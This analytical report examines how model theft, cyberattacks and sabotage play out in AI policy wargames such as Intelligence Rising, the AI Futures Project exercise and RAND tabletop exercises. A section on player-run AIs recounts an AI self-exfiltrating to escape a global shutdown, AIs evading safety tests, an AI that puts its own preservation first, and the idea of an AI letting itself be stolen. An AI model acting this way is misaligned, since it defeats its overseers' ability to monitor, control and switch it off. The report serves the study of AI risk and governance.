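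The global stability score can also discourage attacks. It starts at 7 out of 10, and in the facilitators' example it falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth round, partly because of hostile acts between the United States and China. Everyone loses if it reaches zero, so an attack that becomes public late in the game could make the attacker lose along with the victim. Copying a model is safer as long as nobody finds out, so this rule probably deters open sabotage more than theft.

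The limit on actions reduces the number of thefts more than the share of sessions with a theft. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, cutting attempts from ten to five per session halves the expected number of successful thefts, from 3 to 1.5, but lowers the chance of at least one only from 97% to 83%. Facilitators could make theft considerably harder to attempt and still remember it happening in most of their games.

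## What does a theft do to the race between the players?

A successful theft late in Intelligence Rising can turn a race with one likely winner into a race with two. In the sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, one bloc (a government team and the company teams that play alongside it) often led in AI research by then while the other led in cyber power, so the second bloc could steal what the first had built. One more team can then deploy radically transformative AI (RTAI), and under the rules each extra RTAI system makes a bad ending more likely.

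The evidence for these effects is again mostly the impressions of three facilitators, who gave no counts. The game master and several players also described one session in detail, but the decisive attack in that session was sabotage, and nobody copied a model.

### A theft on the last turn

An invented session shows how a theft can change the outcome of the race. Alphabet is one project away from RTAI. The Chinese bloc is a level behind on the technology tree, but its cyber power is 6 to Alphabet's 4. In the last round, Alphabet puts all its researchers on RTAI and succeeds, while the Chinese government uses its secret action to copy the project and also succeeds.

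At the start of the round, Alphabet's players expected to be the only ones with RTAI, but a few minutes later both blocs had it. If the same theft had happened in the second round, Alphabet would have had years of game time to rebuild its lead, improve its defences or make a deal.

The published rules don't describe a step for teams to react to the results of the final round. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that teams sometimes react to these thefts, so facilitators presumably let them. The researchers describe three outcomes but don't say how often each one follows.

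A theft can lead to escalation, with further cyber or military attacks. The victim's bloc usually has less cyber power than the thief's, so hacking the thief to destroy the copy is a poor option, and military force may be the only one left. The facilitators consider a failure to secure AI systems one of the most likely triggers of a full-scale conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, but the facilitators don't say whether a theft came first in any of them.

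Fighting also makes the AI less safe. According to the facilitators, military conflict never improved an endgame. It reduced the number of data centres and researchers, destroyed safety research, and gave each side a strong reason to deploy quickly while neither knew what the other was doing.

A theft can also push the blocs into negotiating. Alphabet's side may have had little reason to offer anything while it expected to win alone. After the theft, neither bloc can keep RTAI from the other, and both would be better off agreeing on how to deploy it. But the players have so little time that endgame negotiations usually fail to produce terms both states accept. When they do draft a hurried agreement, somebody often breaks it, and the session can still end in a cyber or military conflict.

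More time might not be enough. The facilitators give the example of China promising to let Western states develop their own RTAI if China builds it first. Western players would want some assurance that China would keep its word once it had the more powerful system. The facilitators think that would require technical safeguards built into the AI and enough oversight of its development to verify them. Two governments would struggle to arrange this in several years, so players are unlikely to manage it in the last ten minutes of a game.

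Sometimes no team responds to the theft. Both blocs then deploy their systems, and the facilitator rolls to determine whether each is safe. Teams could still hold back at this point, and in almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that option, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that using cyber power late in the game makes a globally bad outcome more likely. They say the same of other events that suddenly change who is ahead, so part of the danger comes from the timing rather than the hacking.

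It is also hard to tell how much of the trouble is due to the theft. Without it, the Chinese bloc in the example would have been about to lose and might have attacked anyway, since the runner-up attacks the leader in quite a few games. Once the Chinese bloc has its own copy, it has less reason to attack Alphabet, but the American bloc has a new reason to attack China. A theft may therefore change which side attacks, with less effect on whether anyone attacks at all. Testing this would require comparing close races that had a late theft with close races that didn't.

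### Why an extra system is dangerous

When more than one team reaches RTAI on the final turn, the facilitator rolls separately for each system's safety. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone, including a team whose own system was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that more than one team often reaches RTAI, and they call this pattern "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

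They don't publish the odds, and facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged a system's safety. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 70% chance of being safe and that the rolls are independent. The chance of a good ending is then 70% with one system, 49% with two (0.7 × 0.7, because both rolls have to succeed), and about 34% with three.

| RTAI systems deployed | Chance that all are safe, at 70% each | Safety each would need for a 70% chance overall |
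|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 84% |
| 3 | 34% | 89% |
| 4 | 24% | 91% |

The last column shows how much extra safety work a second system requires. To get back to the 70% that Alphabet would have had alone, each bloc would have to raise the safety of its system to about 84%, at a point in the game when it has almost no time for research.

Given the same numbers, a losing team might steal anyway. If only Alphabet deploys RTAI, the Chinese bloc can't win. After the theft, both blocs win if both systems are safe. The Chinese bloc's chance of winning rises from zero to 49%, Alphabet's falls from 70% to 49%, and the chance that everyone loses rises from 30% to 51%. Stealing therefore makes sense for a team that only wants to win, but not for one that would much rather see Alphabet win than risk a catastrophe.

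A stolen system might well be less safe than the original. The facilitators list several reasons why some teams enter the endgame with much better safety research than others:

- Developers may keep safety research private because publishing it would reveal how to build more capable AI.
- Other teams may ignore the safety research that is public, or lack the technical skill to use it.
- They may not have time to adapt safety research to a system it wasn't originally meant for.

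The lack of time seems to matter especially for a thief that steals the system on the last turn. If its copy has a 40% chance of being safe and Alphabet's has a 70% chance, the chance of a good ending falls to 28%.

The thief could also be more careful than the victim. In the facilitators' experience, players on the Chinese government team take safety at least as seriously as those on the US government team, and both tend to be more responsible than the companies. A Chinese government that steals from an American company might therefore do better on its safety roll than the company does. That would limit the added risk but couldn't remove it. Even if the Chinese copy has a 90% chance of being safe, the combined chance is 63%, lower than if Alphabet had deployed alone.

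Separate rolls are a questionable way to model a pure copy, though. If the Chinese bloc runs exactly the system that Alphabet trained, the copy has the same flaws as the original, so it is probably safe if the original is, unless the thief retrains it or uses it for something more dangerous. If the two were always safe or unsafe together, the chance of a good ending would stay at 70% however many copies there were. The fall to 49% better describes two systems that different teams built independently, including one that a thief developed from stolen methods. So in this respect the game may exaggerate the danger of stolen model weights compared with that of stolen algorithmic secrets.

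An earlier theft could also make the owner's system less safe. Companies racing for RTAI tend to neglect safety until the end, then hurriedly assign researchers to the safety technologies they have missed. A company that discovers a theft may decide it can no longer spare a round for this. If that reduced each system's chance of being safe from 70% to 60%, the chance that both are safe would be 36%.

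Several players can win the race together without a theft. In the facilitators' example, several companies train RTAI at once after a basic research breakthrough becomes public, either because a team released its work or because the facilitator introduced an independent discovery. Publishing research can therefore help more teams finish than stealing it, because every team can use a published result while a theft normally helps one bloc.

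### Finding a secret project

Spying can change the race even if the spies take nothing. A team that learns of a rival's secret RTAI project may decide to attack it, as in the facilitators' examples of joint operations against Alphabet and Tencent.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain these attacks by what players expect to happen if the rival succeeds. RTAI may give its owner, or seem to give it, such a large advantage that other states could no longer resist. Players who are behind may see deployment as a threat to their state's survival and feel justified in attacking first if there is no prior agreement on what happens to them afterwards. They also worry about whose values the AI will spread. When China wins in these games, the AI spreads values that the facilitators describe as very much Chinese, and an American victory spreads Western ones.

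The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts come to nothing because a state that was behind started a conflict to prevent its adversary from becoming permanently dominant. Even if the leader had a 90% chance of building a safe system, its rivals weren't willing to live under it.

In other games, a government may use military force to stop a rival country's leading companies, partly because they neglect safety. China does this more often, when the race narrows to two American companies that are cutting corners on safety to beat each other.

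Players' roles probably also affect how they interpret a discovery. Avin and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others in which role-players interpreted the same briefing material differently depending on their assigned role. Alphabet's players may regard their secret project as a sensible precaution, while China's players may see it as preparation for world domination.

Theft increases the number of teams that finish, but discovery followed by sabotage reduces it. If two teams are about to deploy and one destroys the other's project, only one safety roll remains, and with the invented odds the chance of a good ending rises from 49% to 70%. But if the fighting reduces the surviving system's chance of being safe to below 49%, a good ending is less likely than if both teams had deployed.

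### Building up cyber power

A team that holds a 3-point lead in cyber power for a full round wins the game without needing theft or sabotage. This lead represents a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the other teams can no longer effectively oppose the leader. Such a game may end without RTAI or a safety roll. Few games end this way, but the rule can still influence the race, because rivals who notice a 3-point lead have one round to close the gap and may act recklessly to do so.

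Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a large gap in either cyber power or hard power between the American and Chinese blocs is destabilising and reduces the chances of deploying safe RTAI. But they found that building up cyber power can be more destabilising than building up hard power. They tentatively suggest that this is because teams can build cyber power in private, and because hacking seems to many players to break fewer norms than military force.

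Rivals can protest against a public military build-up, negotiate over it or match it step by step. They may discover a secret cyber build-up only when the gap is already dangerous. They then have to respond all at once, possibly after making promises they would not have made if they had known.

The difference in norms matters because a team with strong hackers may be more willing to use them than a team with a strong army would be to invade. The victim may not see the attack as minor, especially if it has lost its lead in RTAI.

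This compares build-ups, so it doesn't mean that a cyber attack does more damage than a war. The result also depends on how the game handles secrecy. Real governments hide some weapons programmes, and real companies announce some of their security spending. If facilitators let players build weapons in secret, or made teams disclose their security spending, the difference might shrink.

### The AI Safety Camp game

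A group from the fifth AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers to the field do AI safety research in teams, played a game in which nearly all of this came up except theft. Ross Gruetzemacher was the game master, two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. Gruetzemacher, the China and Alphabet players, and one of the United States players published accounts of the session.

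The game probably took place on Saturday 27 February 2021. The players say they played on a Saturday, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a remote session on that date, which Gruetzemacher alone facilitated for a non-academic training course. If this is the right session, it is one of the 43 in their study.

#### China's secret build-up

The China player had played before and asked for the role. The player planned to seem cooperative while gaining the upper hand over the Americans, whom the player expected to be kind people who cared more about safe AI than about winning. At first the player intended to build up AI research in secret, but switched to cyber power in the first round. China began with a cyber power of 5, against 4 for the United States, and a 3-point lead would win the game. Rivals would also struggle to trace a cyber build-up or blame China for it.

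China committed large resources to secret actions from the start. It rolled badly in the first two rounds, but Gruetzemacher says the investment still produced recurring benefits, which grew into a powerful lead. Another facilitator might have ruled that a failed roll produced nothing, and the game could have gone very differently.

Meanwhile, China spent 4 points of soft power on a public appeal. It said the rapid growth of AI threatened Chinese and world security. In return for responsible behaviour, it asked the United States and Alphabet to share their intellectual property, the kind of research that teams in other games steal.

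#### The Singapore Agreement

The US team wanted an international institution that would promote safety research and stop work on more capable AI. The team first made a modest proposal to put all safety results in the public domain. This developed into the Singapore Agreement, which the players named after the voice channel where they negotiated it. Under the agreement, the United States would prevent Alphabet from working on more capable AI, and China would do the same with Tencent.

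The negotiations took six years of game time, or three rounds. At one point a confrontation near Taiwan escalated, with each side sinking one of the other's ships, and the AI talks stopped for that round. China backed down because the agreement depended on peace.

The resulting agreement was weak. Nobody was responsible for settling disputes, and the governments had no guaranteed way to check on each other. Companies that no player controlled had not signed and continued their research. Tencent and Alphabet spent soft power trying to persuade them to stop, with limited success. The American players had believed the agreement would freeze the race, and only later realised that it covered just part of the industry.

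It also lacked a clause that one of the Americans had written into the first draft. Under this clause, China would have accepted a no-hacking agreement and given up 1 point of cyber power. After talking to Alphabet, the American asked the China player to post an amended draft quickly so they could sign before the round ended. The American signed the new version without noticing that the clause was missing.

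The China player describes the omission as neglecting to copy a line across, but also as an example of being sneaky, so it is unclear how deliberate it was. One point of cyber power would probably not have decided the game. The clause would have mattered more as a public promise, because other countries could have accused China of breaking it. As the player pointed out, leaving it out let China continue its build-up without violating anything it had signed.

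#### Alphabet's breach

By the time the Americans realised how strong China had become, it was close to winning on cyber power alone. One of them suggested to Alphabet that it research autonomous cyber weapons to keep China from winning and prolong the game. The research would violate the Singapore Agreement, so the US government would have to deliberately ignore it.

Alphabet took the opportunity to research human-level decision-making, a more ambitious project that was one step short of AGI. Its player worried that companies outside the agreement would build transformative AI first, and reasoned that if anyone was going to build it, Alphabet should, because it had the most talent and had done the most safety research. For protection, Alphabet had already persuaded the United States to assign all its own researchers to a safety technology based on working out what people would want if they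 knew more and thought more clearly.

It did this openly. The player had wanted to keep the research secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, and had expected this one project to be enough. China therefore didn't need spies to discover the project and had time to act before the final step.

The United States had sponsored the agreement that its own company was now breaking. The American who had made the side deal had approved only the cyber weapons. The US team had already used both of its actions, and the round had about two minutes left. The player thought too late of announcing a military takeover of Alphabet and letting the game master decide whether the rules allowed it.

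#### China's attack and the ending

In the story, the breach caused riots and terrorism in the United States and helped Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, win the presidency. China then openly attacked Alphabet. It used 3 points of hard power on a military offensive, which hit the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and 7 points of cyber power to damage Alphabet's servers and block an American military response.

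The China player had previously thought only of anonymous cyber attacks. According to this player, Gruetzemacher mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. That is a reasonable judgement for a game master, since Alphabet had broken a treaty and seemed about to build AGI. But it also means the game master influenced the escalation, so the invasion is weaker evidence about what players do on their own.

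The attack reduced Alphabet to a single unit of talent, and its attempt to build AGI failed. If the dice rule in the briefing slides applied and Alphabet needed only one success, it had a 33% chance with one die and would have had an 87% chance with five.

The Americans also tried to submit to a Chinese-led coalition for peaceful AI, but the necessary bill failed in Congress because of an unfavorable dice roll. President Cotton ordered a nuclear strike on China that was larger than the Chinese attack. He wanted to weaken its technology companies and cyber forces, but the cyber forces were too widely distributed to destroy. The Chinese-led coalition gained a decisive advantage through its cyber power, and the American government ended up close to collapse.

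China developed radically transformative AI as comprehensive AI services instead of a single agent, and spent years checking their safety before full deployment. Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die to determine whether the system was safe, and it was. China then used it to establish global communist rule under its leadership.

None of the accounts mentions anyone copying a model or stealing research. China used its cyber power for sabotage and to hold off the US military. The game therefore can't show what happens after a late theft, though it does show how a secret build-up can push rivals into breaking a treaty. The game ended with one RTAI system and one safety roll, which China could delay for years because it had no competitor left. If China had instead copied Alphabet's research and both had finished, there would have been two rolls and probably much less time for safety checks. But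 the sabotage led to a nuclear strike, so it is hard to call it the safer choice.

#### The players' doubts

Gruetzemacher thought it fairly plausible that Alphabet could have hidden its AGI project from the US government, because the company had more cyber power than the government. He would have wanted to roll dice for the move, but it caught him off guard. He found it less realistic that a company would break an international agreement and announce that it had done so.

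The China player doubted that real leaders would know so clearly that Alphabet was building an AGI that would take over the world. This seems to be the most important objection. In the game, players can see on the technology tree that a rival is one step from the end. A real government would have incomplete intelligence and experts who disagreed about what it meant. It might hesitate to attack over an ambiguous project, or attack one that was never going to work.

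The same player thought the game gave a few individuals too much influence and too clear a view of what their actions would do. The collapse of the American economy should also have caused a worldwide recession, but none came up in the game. The player thought China's strategy broadly resembled how Chinese officials behave, but gave too much weight to the country's reputation abroad. Real politicians would probably care more about keeping their positions at home.

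The American player admitted to switching between a realistic portrayal of a US administration and the role of an altruist in government. The player also objected that one team could win or everyone could lose, but the teams couldn't all win together. Early on, the player supported cooperation because it seemed good, though the game gave no incentive to cooperate, and later agreed to back Alphabet's attempt to build AGI because a Chinese victory seemed worse. In hindsight, the player thought another team's victory was better than everyone losing.

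The speed and force of China's response shocked the Alphabet player. Other companies had been doing capabilities research for years, and neither government had punished them. Nobody was playing those companies, so stopping them wouldn't have helped China beat another team.

This was probably not a typical session. The China player had played the game before and considered this an unfair advantage, while Alphabet's player was still unsure in the last rounds how secret actions worked. Gruetzemacher called it the most interesting and entertaining session he had run since the game went online, which may partly explain why such a detailed record exists.

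## Does theft play the same part when someone plays the AI?

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, unlike in Intelligence Rising, a participant plays the AI, and the story usually opens after China has stolen the leading American model. Players have published accounts of at least five sessions, and no player reports a rival stealing the AI during play. In one session the AI escaped on its own, and the humans lost.

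### A theft before the first turn

The exercise shares its setting with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story about AI systems that speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The project's *About Us* page reports more than 30 runs. A session suits 8 to 14 people and takes four hours, though a commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a 2026 post about a similar game, remembered more than six. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists.

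Players' accounts mention roles for the US president, the leading AI companies, China, Europe, the AI safety community and the AI itself. A facilitator decides what happens, and dice settle some of the biggest questions, including the AI's goals. One commenter wished the game could respond accurately to players' creative strategies instead of depending on quick rulings by a busy facilitator. Any theft in play would also depend on those rulings.

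The standard game starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own version. This theft is an inject, since the players don't choose it or roll dice to decide whether it works. The AI Futures Project starts the game there because it thinks this is the last point in its story that it can predict robustly. It also thinks AI companies are unlikely to become secure enough in the near future to stop China from stealing weights.

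| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by one round | Two years | A few months |
| Who controls the AI | Nobody; the facilitator rolls for its safety | A participant, after dice help to set its values |
| The most valuable model at the start | Nobody has built it | An American company has it, and China has a stolen copy |
| What the organisers report | Theft is among the most common events | Cyberattacks in every run, with no figure for theft |

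The exercise can therefore show whether players steal again, but not whether they would have stolen in the first place. The project's remark that there are "always cyberattacks" doesn't settle even whether they steal again, because the attackers could have been copying models, damaging data centres or attacking a power grid.

The exercise and the story also influenced each other. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and people who play now may already know the story. If a China player assumes that American companies can't protect their models, the assumption may come from the briefing or from *AI 2027*, so it isn't independent support for the forecast.

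### Is a second theft worth the trouble?

China's player starts with much of what a theft could provide and has little time to benefit from another one. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Dean (2025) counts weights as secure against a class of attacker if the owner has a 95% chance of preventing such an attacker from stealing them in under two months. A two-month operation would take up much of a round.

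The first theft also puts the owner on guard. One of the story's writers recalled in an online discussion that the choice of whether to include a second theft had been a toss-up. The writers decided against it partly because better security would make the next operation slower, while China was only two or three months behind. A player could decide against a second theft for the same reason. If China is three months behind and needs three months to copy a model, its own researchers should reach that model's level at about the time the copy arrives. A theft would be more attractive if the American lead were growing, or if China could copy the model faster.

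Algorithmic secrets are easier to steal than weights. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of important research information with 2 terabytes of weights per month and calls the difference about a million-fold, though those figures differ by a factor of about two billion. About 1,000 employees have fairly broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. Bribing one of them might help China's player more than a second copy of the weights, but none of the players mention a bribe in their accounts.

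### What players report

The earliest account dates from November 2024, before the project published *AI 2027*. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a conference session in which he played OpenAI, more or less as its chief executive Sam Altman. The United States combined its AI projects, and he lost the struggle for control of the combined project on a die roll. He then played Elon Musk. Control of the leading AI thus changed hands within one country, and Mowshowitz mentions no theft or espionage.

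His game ended well, but only because the dice had given the AIs nearly ideal values. The players had agreed to a pause too loose to work, and he thought misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. He was struck by how strongly the situation pushed everyone to hand decisions to the AIs. Anyone who refused expected to lose to someone who didn't, so the AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned. An AI in that position has little need to escape or to have someone steal it.

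In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which his character became more capable. Dice rolls determined that his AI wasn't evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. The forum version of his account doesn't mention theft, but it covers only the set-up, so it is very weak evidence about what happened later.

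Exfiltration did matter in a session in Washington, which a participant describes in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the players had every server in every country unplugged, which took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the shutdown had also removed the other AIs that might have opposed it.

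The account doesn't explain how the AI got out, but nobody in it steals the AI for a rival. The escape sounds like what Dean calls self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. The loss was also partly a judgement, because the players largely agreed at the end that the AI would outmanoeuvre everyone else and didn't play that part through.

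If this session used the standard start, China's stolen copy turned out to be a smaller problem than the copies in unknown locations, because governments could find China's copy and agree to switch it off.

Another player has described two variants of the exercise. In "Plan A", the US administration was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects a real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause development. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. China accepted the American deal because the alternative was an American victory in the race, and the humans won easily.

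In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. But it had fewer chips and less influence abroad, and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to compromise. The AIs won easily, mostly by persuasion. Every important actor came to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to advance their own goals. American companies missed the problem because their safety tests were mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AIs avoided.

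The player mentions no theft in either variant. "Optimal China" did include missile strikes that destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip production more valuable. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought China could have played more aggressively by pushing harder for a deal early on. China had little time for any strategy, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

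### How much the missing thefts prove

Apart from Adler's, these accounts cover four of more than 30 sessions. If half of all sessions had a theft during play and every writer mentioned it, the chance of finding no theft in four accounts would be about 6% (0.5⁴). If writers mentioned only one in three of those thefts, a sixth of accounts would include one, and the chance would rise to about 48% ((5/6)⁴).

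The second assumption seems closer to the truth. These are short posts by people who mostly wanted to discuss AI safety, and a rogue AI is more memorable than a copied file. The writers also may not have known about every theft. Still, theft during play probably does not usually decide the outcome of this exercise, because a writer explaining why the humans won or lost would likely have mentioned it.

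The AI player may not be the reason. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adaptation of the exercise in Warsaw. The organisers list roles for governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners, funders and the media, but none for an AI. In the game, American companies built artificial general intelligence, the United States tightened its chip export controls, and the story ended close to a world war, but the organisers report no model theft. The closest event to espionage was a failed undercover investigation in China by animal advocates.

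So a US-China race can take place without a reported theft even when nobody seems to be playing the AI. The differences from Intelligence Rising may be due more to that game's cyber power score, longer timescale or facilitators' many hours of observation than to whether someone plays the AI. The Warsaw players also had other issues to consider.

### What a thief gets when the AI has goals

In Intelligence Rising, a team that steals an advanced system gains a capability and some risk that the system is unsafe. When a participant plays the AI, the stolen system is also a party to the negotiations. If both countries had copies of Adler's AI, each government would be running a system that valued its own survival above human welfare. Each government might still see its copy as protection against the other country.

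This matters most when the humans want to switch the AI off. One government can do that alone before a theft, but afterwards two have to act, and each may fear the other will keep its copy running. To take invented numbers, if each government independently has an 80% chance of shutting down its copy of a dangerous AI in time, the chance that both do is 64%. The AI player can try to lower those odds by persuading one side that the other is cheating.

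A model copied by stealing its weights has the same values as the original, at least until the thief changes them. A model that the thief trains with stolen algorithmic secrets could have different values, for better or worse. This gives a country that worries about misalignment a reason to steal the secrets rather than the weights, although the exercise barely allows enough time for training.

But two copies needn't be on the same side. In "Optimal China", the AI player controlled AIs with different system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model), and these AIs often came into conflict. One of their goals was to follow OpenAI's published rules for its models. They followed principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second, so during a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt.

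An AI like that would presumably take orders from a thief too, as long as the orders didn't violate its principles. Insiders could also seize it without copying anything, by taking over the control room. They would then have both the model and the chips that run it, whereas a foreign thief gets only the model.

Chips mattered a lot in that game. According to one participant, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20% of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions held about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. A thief without many chips would have added one more minor faction that could cause trouble but would struggle to change the balance of power. China's stolen copy is more useful because China has its own data centres, but it still runs fewer copies than the Americans can.

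### Could the AI want someone to steal it?

An AI that expects its owner to shut it down might want to be stolen. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, a reader asked why the story's misaligned AI does so little to resist once its makers catch it. The reader suggested that it could, for example, have influenced politics or let a competitor steal its weights or training secrets in a way that looked like an ordinary security failure. The AI would be well placed to allow such a theft because it helps run the company's cybersecurity.

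One of the story's writers replied that none of this had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The writer found the strategies plausible but wasn't sure they were low-risk, and thought letting a competitor steal the AI might well be riskier than influencing politics. The writer called the objection the best the project had received so far. The reply covers only the games played by then and concerns an AI that helps the thief, so it doesn't show whether human players stole models without the AI's help.

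An AI player has good reasons not to help a rival steal its model. The rival might retrain the copy, control it more tightly or use it as a tool. If the owner discovers that the AI helped, a shutdown becomes much more likely. In the standard game, China already has an earlier model, so the AI gains less from another theft than it would if only one country had a copy. The AI can also wait as long as people are willingly giving it more responsibility.

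None of this is strong evidence about what a real AI would do. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's. A person playing the AI has half an hour per round and would have to arrange a secret deal with another player in the same room, whereas a very capable AI might find a safer way.

Human players might not recognise such a deal either. In *The Endgame*, a role-play by D. Scott Phoenix with about 40 players, three people formed a faction called "The AI". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* reports that some playtesters couldn't tell whether this faction was an independent superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful models. The post doesn't report any model theft in the playtest. For a later version, it suggests assigning a scenario in which hackers seize a powerful model to the players representing the public, not to the AI faction,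 and it lists espionage among possible additions. But a theft could easily cause the same confusion. If a copy of an American model turned up on a server abroad, the players would have to work out whether a rival took it, an employee sold it or the AI sent it there, and each answer would call for a different response.

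## How do officials respond when the attack is written into the scenario?

RAND's exercises for policymakers begin with an attack that the designers wrote, so they provide evidence about how people respond to an attack but not about whether anyone would choose to launch one.

RAND calls the format a "Day After" exercise. It lasts two hours, has two turns and requires no preparation. In the version most relevant to theft, 10 to 16 participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that technology and world politics have otherwise changed little.

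### An attack by an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The US government can't tell who is responsible.

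Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to keep China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

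The United States could not easily mobilise against China and ask it for close cooperation in the same week. If the committee mobilised and the attacker turned out to be an AI, the United States would have antagonised a country whose help it badly needed.

In the second turn, set a week later, the designers reveal that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. In all four runs, participants said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wished a back channel with the Chinese government already existed for such a threat, because it would be difficult to set one up during the crisis.

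Participants also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Participants said that uncertainty would sometimes push them towards more aggressive responses. If they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they would accept more disruption to prevent another one. A government in this position could act forcefully before it knew whom to act against.

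Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. The third group had one official among its 12 members, while all 11 members of the fourth were officials. The large number of analysts probably doesn't explain why participants debated who was responsible and asked for faster attribution, since they did so in every run.

The design of the exercise might explain why participants asked for better attribution. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and made the uncertainty one of the main decisions of the first turn, so such requests were to be expected. The conflict between participants' preferred responses is more informative, but some of it may have come from the list of possible courses of action, supposedly from their staffs, that the designers gave them to discuss. Smith and colleagues also don't report how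 many people favoured each response.

### What this implies for a suspected model theft

None of these participants dealt with a stolen model, so applying their responses to model theft is an inference. If a copy of an American model turned up abroad, the right response to one suspect could likewise make it harder to deal with another.

| Suspect | What participants wanted after the cyberattack | Possible counterpart after a suspected theft (inferred) |
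|---|---|---|
| China | An assertive response to keep China from acting elsewhere | Retaliation, or tighter controls on chip exports |
| Terrorists, or criminals in the case of a theft | A broad coalition that includes China | A joint investigation to find the copy before the thieves sell it |
| The AI itself | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks | A joint search of data centres and an agreement to shut down any copies |

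Finding out that an employee had helped wouldn't settle the matter, because any of these suspects could have bribed or persuaded one.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) covers a government's options for dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks, including diplomatic, law enforcement, financial and military ones. Many of these options, such as sanctions and arrests, require the government to decide whom to blame first. It can still help companies improve their security without knowing who broke in.

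How confident the government should be before retaliating depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose, with invented values, that retaliating against China is worth 1 if China stole the model and −3 if it didn't, while holding back is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that China did it, retaliating has an expected value of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. If investigators put the probability at 60%, the government should hold back, even though China is the most likely thief. If mistaken retaliation were worth −1 instead of −3, the threshold would fall to 50%, and the same evidence would justify retaliating.

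Officials might also respond differently to a theft than to the attack in the exercise. A theft doesn't kill anyone, so the government would be under less public pressure to act within days. There may also be fewer plausible suspects, because few groups have enough chips to make good use of a very advanced model. But the government may not know that a theft has happened, whereas the attack in the exercise was obvious.

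All four of RAND's runs began with the same unsolved attack, so they can't show how responses change as attribution becomes more certain. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes another set of mock Principals Committee games in which the certainty of attribution varied. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks responded to massive cyberattacks by Russia, China or Iran. But the scenarios also differed in destruction and in the international situation, so it would be difficult to isolate the effect of attribution. The Russian scenario, for example, combined very uncertain attribution with a low death toll and a renewed offensive against Ukraine.

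### Criminals and a government-backed model

A government can struggle to respond even when it has a good idea of who the attackers are. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, so these exercises are better evidence about officials than Robot Insurgency is.

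The first turn involves misuse of a model rather than theft. Criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

Shamir and colleagues report that officials had trouble deciding whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a more routine problem. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and turning on a company the state had promoted as a strategic asset. Attribution isn't among the main issues the paper lists.

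The second turn introduced a competing model with equivalent capabilities and few safety constraints. Its weights were open, so anyone could download and run it. In the first turn, the government had some leverage over the developer, but this did not help with the new model.

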